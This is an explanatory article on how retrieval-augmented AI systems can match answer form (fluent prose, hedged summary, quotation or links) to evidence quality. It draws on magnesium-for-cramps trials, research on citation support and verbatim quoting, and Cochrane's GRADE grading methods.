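# Choosing how much an AI system should synthesize when its evidence varies in quality

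## What does it mean to choose how much to synthesize?

Many AI systems answer a question by searching a collection of documents and writing a reply based on the results. The reply may be a confident paragraph in the system's own words, a cautious summary, a few passages copied from the sources, or just a list of links. A developer can use one of these forms for every question or, as a safety measure, vary the form according to how good the retrieved evidence is and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

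### How a system answers from documents

Engineers call the usual design retrieval-augmented generation. It adds a writing step to the older method of web search. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reduces that method to three stages: build an index of the documents, retrieve candidates for a query, and score each candidate for relevance. The index may record which words occur in which document. It may also store each passage as a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Many systems do both. After scoring, a classical search engine shows the ranked list. A retrieval-augmented system instead gives the question and the top few passages to a language model (a program trained to produce text), which writes the reply.

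Each step can go wrong. The search can miss the best document, and the selection step can cut a passage off just before the sentence that qualifies it. The main danger in the writing step is hallucination, where the model produces a statement that is false or unsupported by its sources, in the same tone as everything else. The opposite is faithfulness, which means that the system's words match its sources, even if the sources are wrong. A citation links a statement to the source meant to support it so that a reader can check, but it helps only if the source does support the statement.

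A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, the share of correct answers among those given confidence *p* is *p*. For example, about eighty of every hundred answers given 80% confidence are right. Even a perfectly calibrated system's scores may be useless for telling its good answers from its bad ones, as when it is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer. Stepping down, or fallback, means answering with less synthesis than usual because the evidence does not support more.

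### One question in four forms

Shops sell magnesium supplements for muscle cramps. The fullest account of whether they work is Cochrane's *Magnesium for muscle cramps*, a 2020 review by Garrison and colleagues. Cochrane is an international network whose reviewers gather every trial they can find on a medical question and pool the results where possible. This review covered 11 trials with 735 participants.

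The evidence for older adults is fairly clear. After four weeks, people taking magnesium had 0.18 fewer cramps a week than people taking placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) from 0.84 fewer to 0.49 more. Cramps fell by a quarter or more in about the same share of each group. Garrison and colleagues concluded, mostly with moderate certainty, that magnesium is unlikely to help older adults. Certainty here means how sure one can be that the studies, taken together, show the true effect.

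For leg cramps in pregnancy, however, Garrison and colleagues found five trials with 408 women, judged all five to be at high risk of bias, and could not pool them. Individual trials had conflicting results. In *Oral magnesium for relief in pregnancy-induced leg cramps*, Supakatisant and Phupong (2015) gave 86 women either 300 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo. After four weeks, cramp frequency had halved for 86.0% of the magnesium group and 60.5% of the placebo group. In *Oral magnesium supplementation for leg cramps in pregnancy*, Araújo, Lorena and colleagues (2020) tested the same daily dose, in a different magnesium compound, on 132 women at an earlier stage of pregnancy. Cramps went away for 18 of the 66 women on magnesium and 21 of the 66 on placebo.

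The people who summed up such trials disagreed as well:

- Luo and colleagues, who wrote Cochrane's *Interventions for leg cramps during pregnancy* in 2020, thought that magnesium may reduce cramps, but called the findings inconsistent and the certainty low or very low.
- Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of oral magnesium supplementation for relieving leg cramps during pregnancy*, pooled four trials with 332 women and concluded flatly that it is not effective. Their confidence interval for the change in cramp frequency ran from −1.14 to 0.20, which leaves plenty of room for a real reduction.
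- Kaufman, White and colleagues (2023), in *Does Magnesium Supplementation Treat Nocturnal Leg Cramps?*, advised family doctors against courses shorter than 60 days, in pregnancy or out of it.
- WHO (2023), the United Nations health agency, accepts magnesium as an option for pregnant women who want it. The agency's experts agreed that the evidence is weak but thought harm unlikely at the doses tested.

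The table gives the answer in all four forms for both groups.

| Answer form | Older adults | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer: connected prose that states a conclusion without marked doubt | Magnesium supplements do not prevent muscle cramps in older adults. | Magnesium supplements do not relieve leg cramps in pregnancy. |
| Hedged summary: prose that says how uncertain the conclusion is and why | Magnesium is unlikely to reduce cramps in older adults. Five trials found little difference from placebo, though a small benefit remains possible and most of the trials were short. | It is unclear whether magnesium helps. Some small trials found fewer cramps and others found no difference, and several had design flaws. Harm seems unlikely at the doses tested. |
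| Quoted excerpts: passages copied word for word, with little or no connecting text | "older adult cramp sufferers appear unlikely to benefit from this therapy" (Garrison and colleagues); "limited evidence that magnesium oxide may improve nocturnal leg cramps after 60 days" (Kaufman and colleagues) | "oral magnesium supplement can improve the frequency and intensity of pregnancy-induced leg cramps" (Supakatisant and Phupong); "showed no efficacy of oral magnesium supplementation in the treatment of leg cramps" (Araújo and colleagues) |
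| Links only: a list of sources, with nothing about what they show | Garrison and colleagues; Kaufman and colleagues | Garrison and colleagues; Luo and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Supakatisant and Phupong; Araújo and colleagues; WHO |

The fluent answer is defensible for older adults. It is a little firmer than the evidence, but the trials agree, and a reader who acts on it loses at most a slight benefit. The same kind of answer is misleading for pregnancy, because the system could just as easily have written the opposite. If its search returned only the paper by Liu and colleagues, it would write that magnesium does not work, and if it returned only the paper by Supakatisant and Phupong, it would write that magnesium does. Either answer would be faithful to its source and cite it correctly, so checking for those two things would not catch the problem.

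Human authors lose the conflict in the same way. On leg cramps in pregnancy, the review article *Magnesium* mentions only a negative meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials). *The Role of Magnesium in Pregnancy and in Fetal Programming* calls magnesium a "treatment of choice" for these cramps and reports conflicting results in the next sentence. If a retrieval step cut the passage between those two sentences, the language model would receive only the first.

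So the pregnancy question warrants a hedged summary at most. If the system cannot weigh the trials against each other, excerpts from both sides are safer. The wording of the hedge also matters. *Leg cramps during pregnancy*, an Australian public advice page from Pregnancy, Birth and Baby, states of magnesium and calcium, "There is no clear evidence that these supplements work." This is accurate and easy to read, but readers cannot tell from it whether the trials conflicted or nobody had run one.

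Garrison and colleagues found no randomized trials of magnesium for people who cramp while exercising. A short reply saying so is useful, but a fuller answer about whether magnesium works for them would have no trial evidence to support it.

### Why the form is a safety matter

Someone who reads a fluent answer sees the conclusion but not the evidence behind it. The two sentences in the table's top row look equally well supported, although one rests on five trials that agree and the other on mixed evidence. Readers may also give the text more authority than it deserves. Bender (2024) argued in *Meaning making with artificial agents* that people are very quick to imagine a mind behind any language they encounter.

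The stakes are low with cramps. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) cites a more dangerous case from Dinan and colleagues, in which a person on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asks a chatbot how many drinks they can have that evening. A confident wrong answer, with no easy way to check the source, puts the person in immediate danger, even though the question looks like a simple lookup.

A bare list of links avoids misstatement by leaving the work to the reader. A pregnant woman who received the six links in the table would have to notice that the two trials contradict each other, recognize that Liu and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly than their numbers support, and work out why a health agency accepts a treatment whose benefit nobody has established. Many people would do this badly or not at all. If she opened only the first trial that looked relevant, she could end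 up with the same false confidence a fluent answer would have given her.

A system can make two kinds of error. It commits unsafe synthesis when it gives a fuller form than the evidence supports, and needless fallback when it gives a more cautious form than the evidence requires. A rule that always picks the most cautious form prevents most unsafe synthesis but causes a great deal of needless fallback.

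### Should search synthesize at all?

Researchers debated this before chat assistants became common. Metzler and colleagues, all at Google, argued for direct answers. They said that people with a question want to talk to an expert, but a search engine gives them references instead. They saw the ranked list as a symptom of this failure because it leaves the user to sort through possible answers.

"Rethinking Search", a 2021 paper, uses the example of a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine of the time returned relevant documents with snippets, while a language model returned coherent prose with no hint of how authoritative or complete it was. The paper proposes a system that would write the prose and attach references, as a good Wikipedia article does. Its answers would have to draw on authoritative sources, show where information came from, avoid bias, cover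 diverse perspectives and use words the user understands. According to the paper, the language models of the time could not do this. It calls them "dilettantes" that hallucinate and cannot justify what they write.

Shah and Bender called the plan flawed both technically and conceptually. Their technical criticism has aged badly. They held that language models only manipulate the form of language and that no reasoning is involved when a model gets arithmetic right, but current models do arithmetic and far harder mathematics. They were also criticizing a more radical design than the one that was widely adopted. Metzler and colleagues proposed replacing the search index with a single model that holds the whole collection, and Shah and Bender objected that nothing in such a system reliably ties the text to the page it cites. *Panmodal Information Interaction* (Shah and White, 2024) describes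 systems that keep the ranking and synthesize answers from the top results. This makes it easier to check whether an answer is tied to its source, but does not guarantee that it is.

The conceptual objection to synthesis does not depend on what models can do. People also search to learn what is out there, and a single answer cuts that short. Shah and Bender imagined a tenant who asks who can help them avoid eviction. The matching pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A synthesized answer may draw on any mix of these, and the tenant never sees the full range of sources.

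In their other main example, a user in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on their insurance plan or hospital. Bender told the real story behind it in the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022). A friend waited a long time on hold, then reached a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong plan. Bender said that a person would have asked about the plan first, and that a page of links would have made the different plans easy to spot. So an answer can accurately reflect a good source and still be wrong for the person asking.

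The requirement for diverse perspectives looks like a reply to the eviction case. Shah and Bender had considered it and thought it too weak. A reader who learns that views differ, but not how widely each is supported or what kind of source it comes from, is hardly better informed, and a "both sides" answer can give fringe ideas undeserved credibility. This is a good objection to a poor hedged summary, but a much weaker one to a summary that gives the state of the evidence on each side, as the pregnancy summary in the table tries to do.

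Shah and Bender conceded several weak points in the case for lists. They granted that simple lookup seems well suited to direct answers, except on sensitive topics. They called current results pages, where misinformation sits beside credible sources, "clearly insufficient". They also admitted that the user looking for a nurse might overlook the plan names in a list. They worried about children, people with limited literacy and people searching across languages, who are least able to work through a page of links. For these readers, Metzler and colleagues' demand for plain wording and translation is a strong argument against lists.

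Synthesizing less does not guarantee safety. In 2021 Google answered the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a text snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google had only excerpted the text, but Shah and Bender used the case to show that any direct answer accepts the premise of the question.

The disagreement has since moved to complex questions. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender wrote that the field was rushing ahead without enough study of how people would use the technology. *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* argues instead that AI can help most with complex search tasks, where Shah and Bender most want people to explore sources for themselves. The two papers that opened the dispute are a research proposal and a perspective piece, and neither reports tests with readers. Shah and Bender wrote that "One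 size does not fit all for search", and asked for either several tools with clear hand-offs or one system that supports different kinds of searching. They wanted switching to depend on what the user is trying to do. Metzler and colleagues wanted the authority of the sources to shape what a system writes. Neither paper gives a rule for when weak evidence should change the form of the answer.

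## What does each form of answer give the reader, and what does it cost?

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) ran some of the reader tests missing from the early debate. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, they produced answers to the same questions in several forms, from copied snippets to free prose, and paid people to rate the answers and check the citations.

In an initial survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, because they wanted reliable answers and to know where the information came from. They preferred chatbots for research-heavy tasks with less at stake, because chatbots are convenient and tailor the answer.

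### Five points on a spectrum

An extractive answer consists of source text. In an abstractive answer, the system rewords that text, cuts it, adds to it or draws conclusions from it. Worledge and colleagues defined five operating points along this range by the logical relation between a sentence, *u*, and the set of quotations it cites, *Q*. The notation *Q ⇒ u* means that the quotations imply the sentence, and *Q ⇔ u* means that each implies the other, so both carry the same information.

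| Operating point | Condition | Average length | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is itself a single quotation | 236 words | None, since each snippet is its own source |
| Quoted | *Q ⇔ u*, and *u* contains every quotation word for word | 57 words | 134 of 1,381 (9.7%) |
| Paraphrased | *Q ⇔ u*, in new words | 60 words | 145 of 1,288 (11.3%) |
| Entailed | *Q ⇒ u*; the sentence may omit things or draw a conclusion | 33 words | 115 of 776 (14.8%) |
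| Abstractive | *Q* implies the cited claims in *u*, which may also hold uncited ones | 38 words | 216 of 907 (23.8%) |

The last column is the reverse of citation coverage, the share of sentences whose sources support every claim in them.

The extractive and quoted points both consist of quoted excerpts. The extractive version resembles a page of long search snippets, while the quoted version joins short passages with a few linking words. The study did not test a bare list of links, which would lie beyond the extractive end. The other three points are prose in the system's own words. Each could be either a fluent answer or a hedged summary, because the conditions restrict where claims come from but not how confidently the system states them. For example, the flat claim "Magnesium does not relieve leg cramps in pregnancy" and the hedged claim "trials of magnesium in pregnancy disagree" can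 both be entailed sentences. The first needs a quotation from a single negative paper, and the second needs quotations from at least two papers that conflict.

### What readers gained and lost

The 480 test questions came from four sources: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several pages, and consumer health questions. For the two search sets, Worledge and colleagues took the top 50 Google results, cut them into passages of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. The other two sets came with passages known to contain the answer.

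OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote ten versions of the quoted answer, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in the chosen answers were quotation. GPT-4 rewrote the quoted answer to make the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, so all of them were based on the same quotations. Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google service looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot as the public used it in August and September 2024.

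Thirty-one crowdworkers rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility, and judged whether the citations supported each sentence. The researchers also recorded how long each person took to decide whether a sentence's citations supported all of it (the "time to verify"). They divided each time by that person's average for quoted sentences, because some people read faster than others.

Perceived utility rose by as much as 200% from the extractive to the abstractive end, but which changes helped depended on the question. For questions that combine facts, paraphrasing the quotations added nothing, while the entailed version added a lot. For third-grade explanations, each step away from the source wording helped. However, just paraphrasing the quotations increased verification time by more than 40%, and the slowest system's answers took three times as long to verify as quotations. Verification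 time also rose for fully supported sentences, so errors alone don't explain the increase.

Coverage fell by more than half between the two ends of the spectrum, but the table shows little of that drop between the quoted and entailed answers. The sharp drop came when the system wrote first and looked for citations later. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences that needed them when GPT-4 answered first, and 15.0% when Gemini did. Readers still rated Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones. For a system that chooses its passages before it writes, the main drawback of moving from quotations to a summary is that it takes more of the reader's time.

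Unsupported sentences are also harder to spot in entailed answers than in quoted ones. In quoted answers, 68% of them had no citation, which a reader notices at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% had a good citation that backed only part of the sentence, which a reader can discover only by checking the source. The utility ratings do not correct for this, because the raters often didn't know enough to tell whether an answer was true, so a convincing wrong answer could score well.

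An earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), found the same conflict between usefulness and support in commercial products. It put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 annotators checked the responses. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The correlation between accurate citation and perceived utility was −0.96, but this is based on only four data points, one per product.

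Liu and colleagues attributed the conflict to copying. Products whose sentences stayed closer to the cited pages cited more accurately, but the copied text did not always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced statements about biological evolution with correct citations, while YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph with no citations. Liu and colleagues did not think the conflict was inevitable, and the 2024 experiment partly supports this view. In all the versions that GPT-4 built from preselected quotations, between 95% and 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence.

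### Where quotation fails

Worledge and colleagues sampled 1,383 citations from quoted answers, and three failed, all because the quotation was out of context. In one case, a user asked about the right to property under India's constitution, and the system quoted, word for word, a sentence calling it a legal right but not a fundamental one. The sentence came from a multiple-choice exercise that asked students which statements were correct, so it was not presented there as fact.

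Quoted answers more often failed by giving the premises and leaving out the conclusion. One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer gave four relevant passages: Enrique Dawi directed the first film, which is Argentine; Dawi was an Argentine director; Reg Traviss directed the second film; and Traviss is a British director. It did not state that the directors come from different countries.

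The paraphrased version was no shorter, and it no longer established either director's nationality. It described Dawi as recognized for contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss as known for work in the British film industry. The entailed version was a single sentence, which answered no and stated that one director was Argentine and the other British. It cited three of the four quotations but left out the one that calls Dawi an Argentine director. This is the best of the three answers for most readers, but it shows that a correct answer can omit some of the evidence that supports it.

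Of 40 quoted answers of this kind that raters had marked down, 21 gave the premises without stating the conclusion. This problem was rarer on other types of question, where length or style hurt the answers more. One quoted answer about how often to check blood sugar with diabetes used nine quotations, several of them about how a finger-prick test works, while the entailed version needed four sentences. Another, meant for a third-grader, described the Episcopal Church in words like "bicameral" and "synodical".

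Quotation also depends on good retrieval. The systems that wrote from retrieved passages gave no answer to 44 of 300 search questions, mostly because the search found nothing suitable. When the dataset supplied the right passages, the systems answered all 300.

### Which form for which task

Worledge and colleagues concluded that no single form suits every use. They recommended extractive or quoted answers where errors would have serious consequences and the sources already put the information in usable form, as when a lawyer is searching for relevant case documents. They recommended abstractive answers for brainstorming or creative writing, where checking matters little. Simplifying a patient's medical records is harder, because it needs both accuracy and new wording. They suggested paraphrased or entailed text for this, checked by an expert, but admitted that none of the forms served such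 tasks well.

They also proposed that a general-purpose system choose the form to suit the query. It would favor quotation for health advice and free prose for birthday party ideas. It would use the entailed form for questions that call for a conclusion and the abstractive form for those that call for a simpler style. These rules conflict when a worried patient with limited reading skills asks about a drug, because the question calls for both quotation and simpler language. To make the choice less rigid, the researchers suggested letting users pick the form, or quoting the most important claims within an answer and writing the rest more freely, as journalists do.

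All this advice sorts questions by stakes and by the kind of writing they need, but not by the quality of the evidence, because the study assumed that pages retrieved from Google were trustworthy and up to date. Under the study's routing rules, the two magnesium questions would probably get the same form of answer, even though the trials agree for older adults and conflict for pregnancy.

### How word-for-word systems work

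The most direct way to guarantee that a quotation is exact is to keep the language model from writing it. VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, retrieves passages in the usual way, and a model marks the spans of text that bear on the question. A program then copies those spans into the answer unchanged. *EvidenT* (2026), a framework for answering questions from company documents, also relies on extraction. Its developers did not design it for synthesis and have not yet tested it on users.

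*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies VerbatimRAG to the ACL Anthology, a library of more than 100,000 papers on language technology. Its developers trained a small model to label each token (a word or piece of a word) as relevant or not. The system drops selections shorter than ten characters and joins neighboring ones separated by a small gap.

Marking the right words was difficult. The researchers annotated 100 passages by hand, five for each of 20 queries. Their small model had a precision of 65.4%, so about a third of the words it selected were ones the annotators had not marked. Its recall was 45.4%, so it missed more than half of the words they had marked. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 53.6%, which was still the best in the test. The strongest general language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7%.

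The large models tended to select too much. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant, and the small model selected nothing from 60. One large model, when prompted for fuller passages, selected nothing from only 35. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, four of the ten configurations selected other facts about dataset sizes or labels from a passage that never mentioned downsampling. But the benchmark is very small, and Recski and colleagues, who annotated it themselves, found it hard to decide which words should be selected, so some of the low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement.

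Other systems have a language model write the quotations, then use string matching to check that the exact text appears in the source. The check matters because models do not always copy faithfully when told to. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,340 quotations that an open model had produced from 162 documents about climate storytelling. The researchers' program flagged 84 as doubtful, and they confirmed that 79 of these were wrong. The model had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers reviewed only the flagged quotations, so the true number of errors may be higher.

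The program underlined each quotation in green for a strong match with the source, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Green did not require an exact match, so the program could apparently still use it for a quotation that was missing one word, even if that word was "not".

Xu and colleagues tested the colors on 26 writers, filmmakers and other creative professionals, who edited scripts both with and without them. Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times with the colors, up from 3.46 without. The increase may not mean much more checking, because 525 of the 555 hovers in the colored version were over the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Hovers over the numbered citation badges, which both versions had, fell from about 90 in total to 30. Participants opened sources slightly more often and found checking slightly easier, but neither change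 was statistically significant. Their trust in the system did rise. Doubtful quotations drew almost four times as many hovers each as strong ones, so the colors did direct attention sensibly.

A developer can also train a model to quote from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, called their method Quote-Tuning. It scores a text *x* against a trusted collection *C*, in their case Wikipedia:

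QUIP(*x*) = (number of 25-character sequences in *x* that also occur in *C*) / (number of 25-character sequences in *x*)

The researchers sampled several answers to each question, paired one that quoted more with one of similar length that quoted less, and trained the model to produce answers more like the first. A small Llama 2 model's score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on Google search questions and from 25.7% to 59.2% when it continued Wikipedia passages. The share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, but the answers became slightly less informative.

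This gives the reader less than a real quotation does. Twenty-five characters is only four or five words, so a model could build a false sentence mostly from fragments that appear in Wikipedia. *Verifiable by Design* acknowledges that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. The score also does not measure whether a quotation is complete or useful.

### Is extraction "hallucination-free"?

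Recski and colleagues describe their approach as hallucination-free. This is true in the narrow sense that when a program copies the text, the answer cannot contain words that are missing from the source. If a model writes the quotations, that guarantee holds only if a strict check removes every mismatch. In either case, readers may still misunderstand the quoted words.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries made entirely of extracts and found at least one of five kinds of fault in 30.3% of them. The summaries came from 16 systems that predate today's chatbots. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to collect some of it. One summary left out the sentences about trash but kept the next one, which began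 "That's why", so the army seemed to be going because most climbers fail. Another system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before a fragment about cleaning up the trash, which made the cleanup appear to be the cause of the deaths.

Most of the faults were milder. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "this" that didn't clearly refer to anything. In 10.7%, a connecting word like "but" appeared without the sentence it responded to. False connections like the Everest one were much rarer. In 3.9% of summaries a word referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% linked statements wrongly. Another 4.9% misled readers in some other way, for example through a one-sided selection.

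The 30.3% is hard to compare with the three failures in 1,383 citations from the GPT-4 study, because it is the share of whole summaries with any of five faults, while the three failures are single citations that support nothing in their sentence. GPT-4 was probably also better at choosing passages than the older systems. Still, string matching would have passed every one of these summaries. The system that made the fewest errors in the 2022 study copied the first three sentences of each article, which suggests that longer, unbroken passages are safer than scattered sentences.

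Copying a bad source does not correct it either. Some participants in the climate study complained about outdated sources and about answers that were "misleading and not factually correct".

### What newer models have changed

The larger models almost always copy quotations accurately, but they often quote too little to support the whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to write short prose and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. Another language model then judged whether the quotation alone supported every detail of the claim.

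| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Some small models still failed to copy quotations correctly. Claude Opus 5 almost never did, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims, though they nearly always supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for other quotations, they found full support for most of the remaining claims (last column). So its sources supported most of what the model wrote, but it often quoted too little of them to show this.

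These figures come from a stricter test than the one in the GPT-4 study, so they do not mean that models have become worse since 2024. The annotators in the GPT-4 study could read each quotation within its original passage, while the judge in this one saw only the question, the claim and the quotation. The stricter test is closer to how a busy clinician would read the answer, looking only at the quotation. An easy fix may be to search for a fuller quotation before showing the answer.

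Many systems shorten the retrieved text before writing to save computation, which can make their citations look more precise than they are. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several ways of shortening the text on 944 factual questions. When one model summarized the sources and another answered from the summary, the citations scored 0.86 out of 1 for precision against the summary but only 0.12 against the original text. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". Selecting whole sentences instead of summarizing kept the score between 0.43 and 0.49, close to the 0.51 for the full text, but the answers got worse as the system kept less text.

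The size of the gap is uncertain. Mody used one automatic judge both to trace summaries back to their sources and to score the citations, and did not check its judgments against human ones. The judge found an original passage for only about 41% of the summary text, and it may have missed passages that supported some of the rest. The model writing the answers was also small. Still, a system that falls back on excerpts has to take them from the original documents, because quoting its own summary is not quoting the source.

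## What makes evidence strong enough, and can a system tell?

A system needs a way to judge its evidence before it can choose a form of answer to suit it. Medical reviewers follow a written procedure for this, which also determines how firmly they word each conclusion. Language models can now make some of the same judgments, but they detect when a text lacks an answer more often than when it is vague, disputed or wrong.

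### How medical reviewers grade evidence

The most widely used procedure is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organizations have adopted it, including WHO and Cochrane. The "moderate certainty" in Cochrane's magnesium review is a GRADE rating. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers.

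GRADE rates the certainty of all the studies of one outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high. Other studies usually start at low, because the people who received a treatment may have differed from those who did not. Reviewers then look for five problems, and usually lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

| Reason for rating down | What reviewers look for | Example |
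|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Predictable assignment to groups, no blinding, many dropouts | In the only study of long-term symptoms after slipped-disc surgery, the surgeon rated the results |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ widely without explanation | Surgery on a neck artery helps people with severe narrowing and seems to harm those with mild narrowing, so reviewers report the groups separately instead of rating down |
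| Indirectness | Studies of different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes | Most trials enrolled people with diabetes, but the question concerns everyone with heart disease |
| Imprecision | Few participants or events, so a wide range of effects fits the data | The confidence interval includes both no effect and an important benefit |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavorable results never appeared | Fourteen small trials, most with heavy sponsor involvement, reported large benefits from flavonoids for hemorrhoids |

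Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for studies without randomization. In observational studies of bicycle helmets, the odds of head injury for helmeted cyclists were less than a third of those for other cyclists (odds ratio 0.31). Bias alone is unlikely to produce so large a difference, so Schünemann and colleagues suggest rating the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Reviewers can also raise a rating if larger doses bring larger effects, or if every likely bias would have made the effect look smaller.

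Each outcome gets its own certainty rating, so one review can support both a firm statement and a very tentative one. The handbook's example is a review of nine studies of compression stockings on long flights. For low-risk travelers, stockings cut symptomless clots in the deep veins from about 10 per 1,000 people to 1, with high certainty. Clots in surface veins fell from 13 per 1,000 to 6, but the confidence interval included a small increase, so certainty was moderate. Swelling fell by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but certainty was low because nobody had validated the scale and the people measuring the swelling knew who wore stockings. A system that attached one confidence level to its whole answer would misstate the certainty of at least two of these results.

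Reviewers can't apply GRADE as a formula, because they have to judge which problems with the evidence count as serious. Under the handbook, two people should rate the evidence independently, agree on a rating and write down their reasons.

### Words for each level

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) matches each level of certainty to specific wording. The verb indicates the size of the effect, and a qualifier indicates the certainty.

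| Certainty | If the treatment seems to help | If it seems to make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

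Santesso and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a review of programs that waived fees for cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled (risk ratio 1.94), but the certainty of the evidence was low. A reader told only that waiving fees increases uptake would wrongly think the question was settled. They also advise against phrases such as "limited evidence" and "insufficient evidence", which confuse readers.

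The researchers developed the wording in workshops and then surveyed 110 people. They planned to revise any statement that more than 40% of respondents found unacceptable. The wordings for high and moderate certainty easily met this standard, but respondents disagreed about how to express low certainty. Half found "appears" unacceptable, and some thought it sounded supernatural. Even more, 57%, found "suggests" unacceptable, yet it stayed in the final list as an alternative to "may". Some respondents complained that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not".

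The survey shows what experts find acceptable, since 72% of respondents described themselves as specialists in review or guideline methods and only 13% as readers of reviews. It did not test whether the public understands the words as intended. The wording also omits the reason for the doubt. An early version had different phrases for different problems, but the researchers dropped them because the level already reflects every problem. A system that adopts the template has to add the reason itself, as in "Stockings may reduce swelling, but the people measuring it knew who wore them."

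### When reviewers stop pooling

Reviewers use GRADE to decide how firmly to state a result, but they follow separate rules to decide whether to combine the studies at all. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describes these rules. The preferred method is meta-analysis, which needs the size of each study's effect and a measure of its precision. If studies do not report both, reviewers use a method that needs less information.

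| What the studies provide | What reviewers do | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Size and precision of each effect | Meta-analysis | The average effect and its margin of error |
| Size only | Give the median and range | How large the effects were, with small studies counting as much as large ones |
| P values and directions | Combine the P values | Whether at least one study shows an effect |
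| Directions only | Count how many effects point each way | Whether there is any sign of an effect |
| Any results with major concerns about bias | Show them in tables and charts, uncombined | What each study reported |

A P value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. Fisher's method combines those of *k* studies as follows:

χ² = −2 (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_k), compared with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom

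Suppose three small trials each have a one-sided P value of 0.10, which by convention is too weak to count as a finding. Fisher's method combines them into a chi-squared statistic of 13.8 with six degrees of freedom, which gives a P value of about 0.03. Together, the trials are good evidence that the treatment worked in at least one of them, but the combined P value doesn't measure how well it worked.

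McKenzie and Brennan reject the common shortcut of counting how many studies found a statistically significant benefit. If two studies find the same effect but only one is large enough for it to reach significance, the count is one for and one against, even though the studies agree. Unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, adding more studies pushes the method's chance of detecting a real effect toward zero.

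A language model can easily make this mistake. If it reads ten abstracts and writes "most studies found no benefit", it has counted votes, probably by statistical significance, because abstracts usually report results that way. McKenzie and Brennan list such phrases as signs that human authors have counted votes, perhaps without noticing.

Reviewers reduce synthesis in steps, much as an AI system might move from a fluent answer toward excerpts and links, but they take most of those steps because data are missing. Only the last step, showing results without combining them, responds to distrust of the studies. McKenzie and Brennan also warn that a study-by-study account can favor some findings without justification, and that readers left to make sense of the results may tally the studies for and against.

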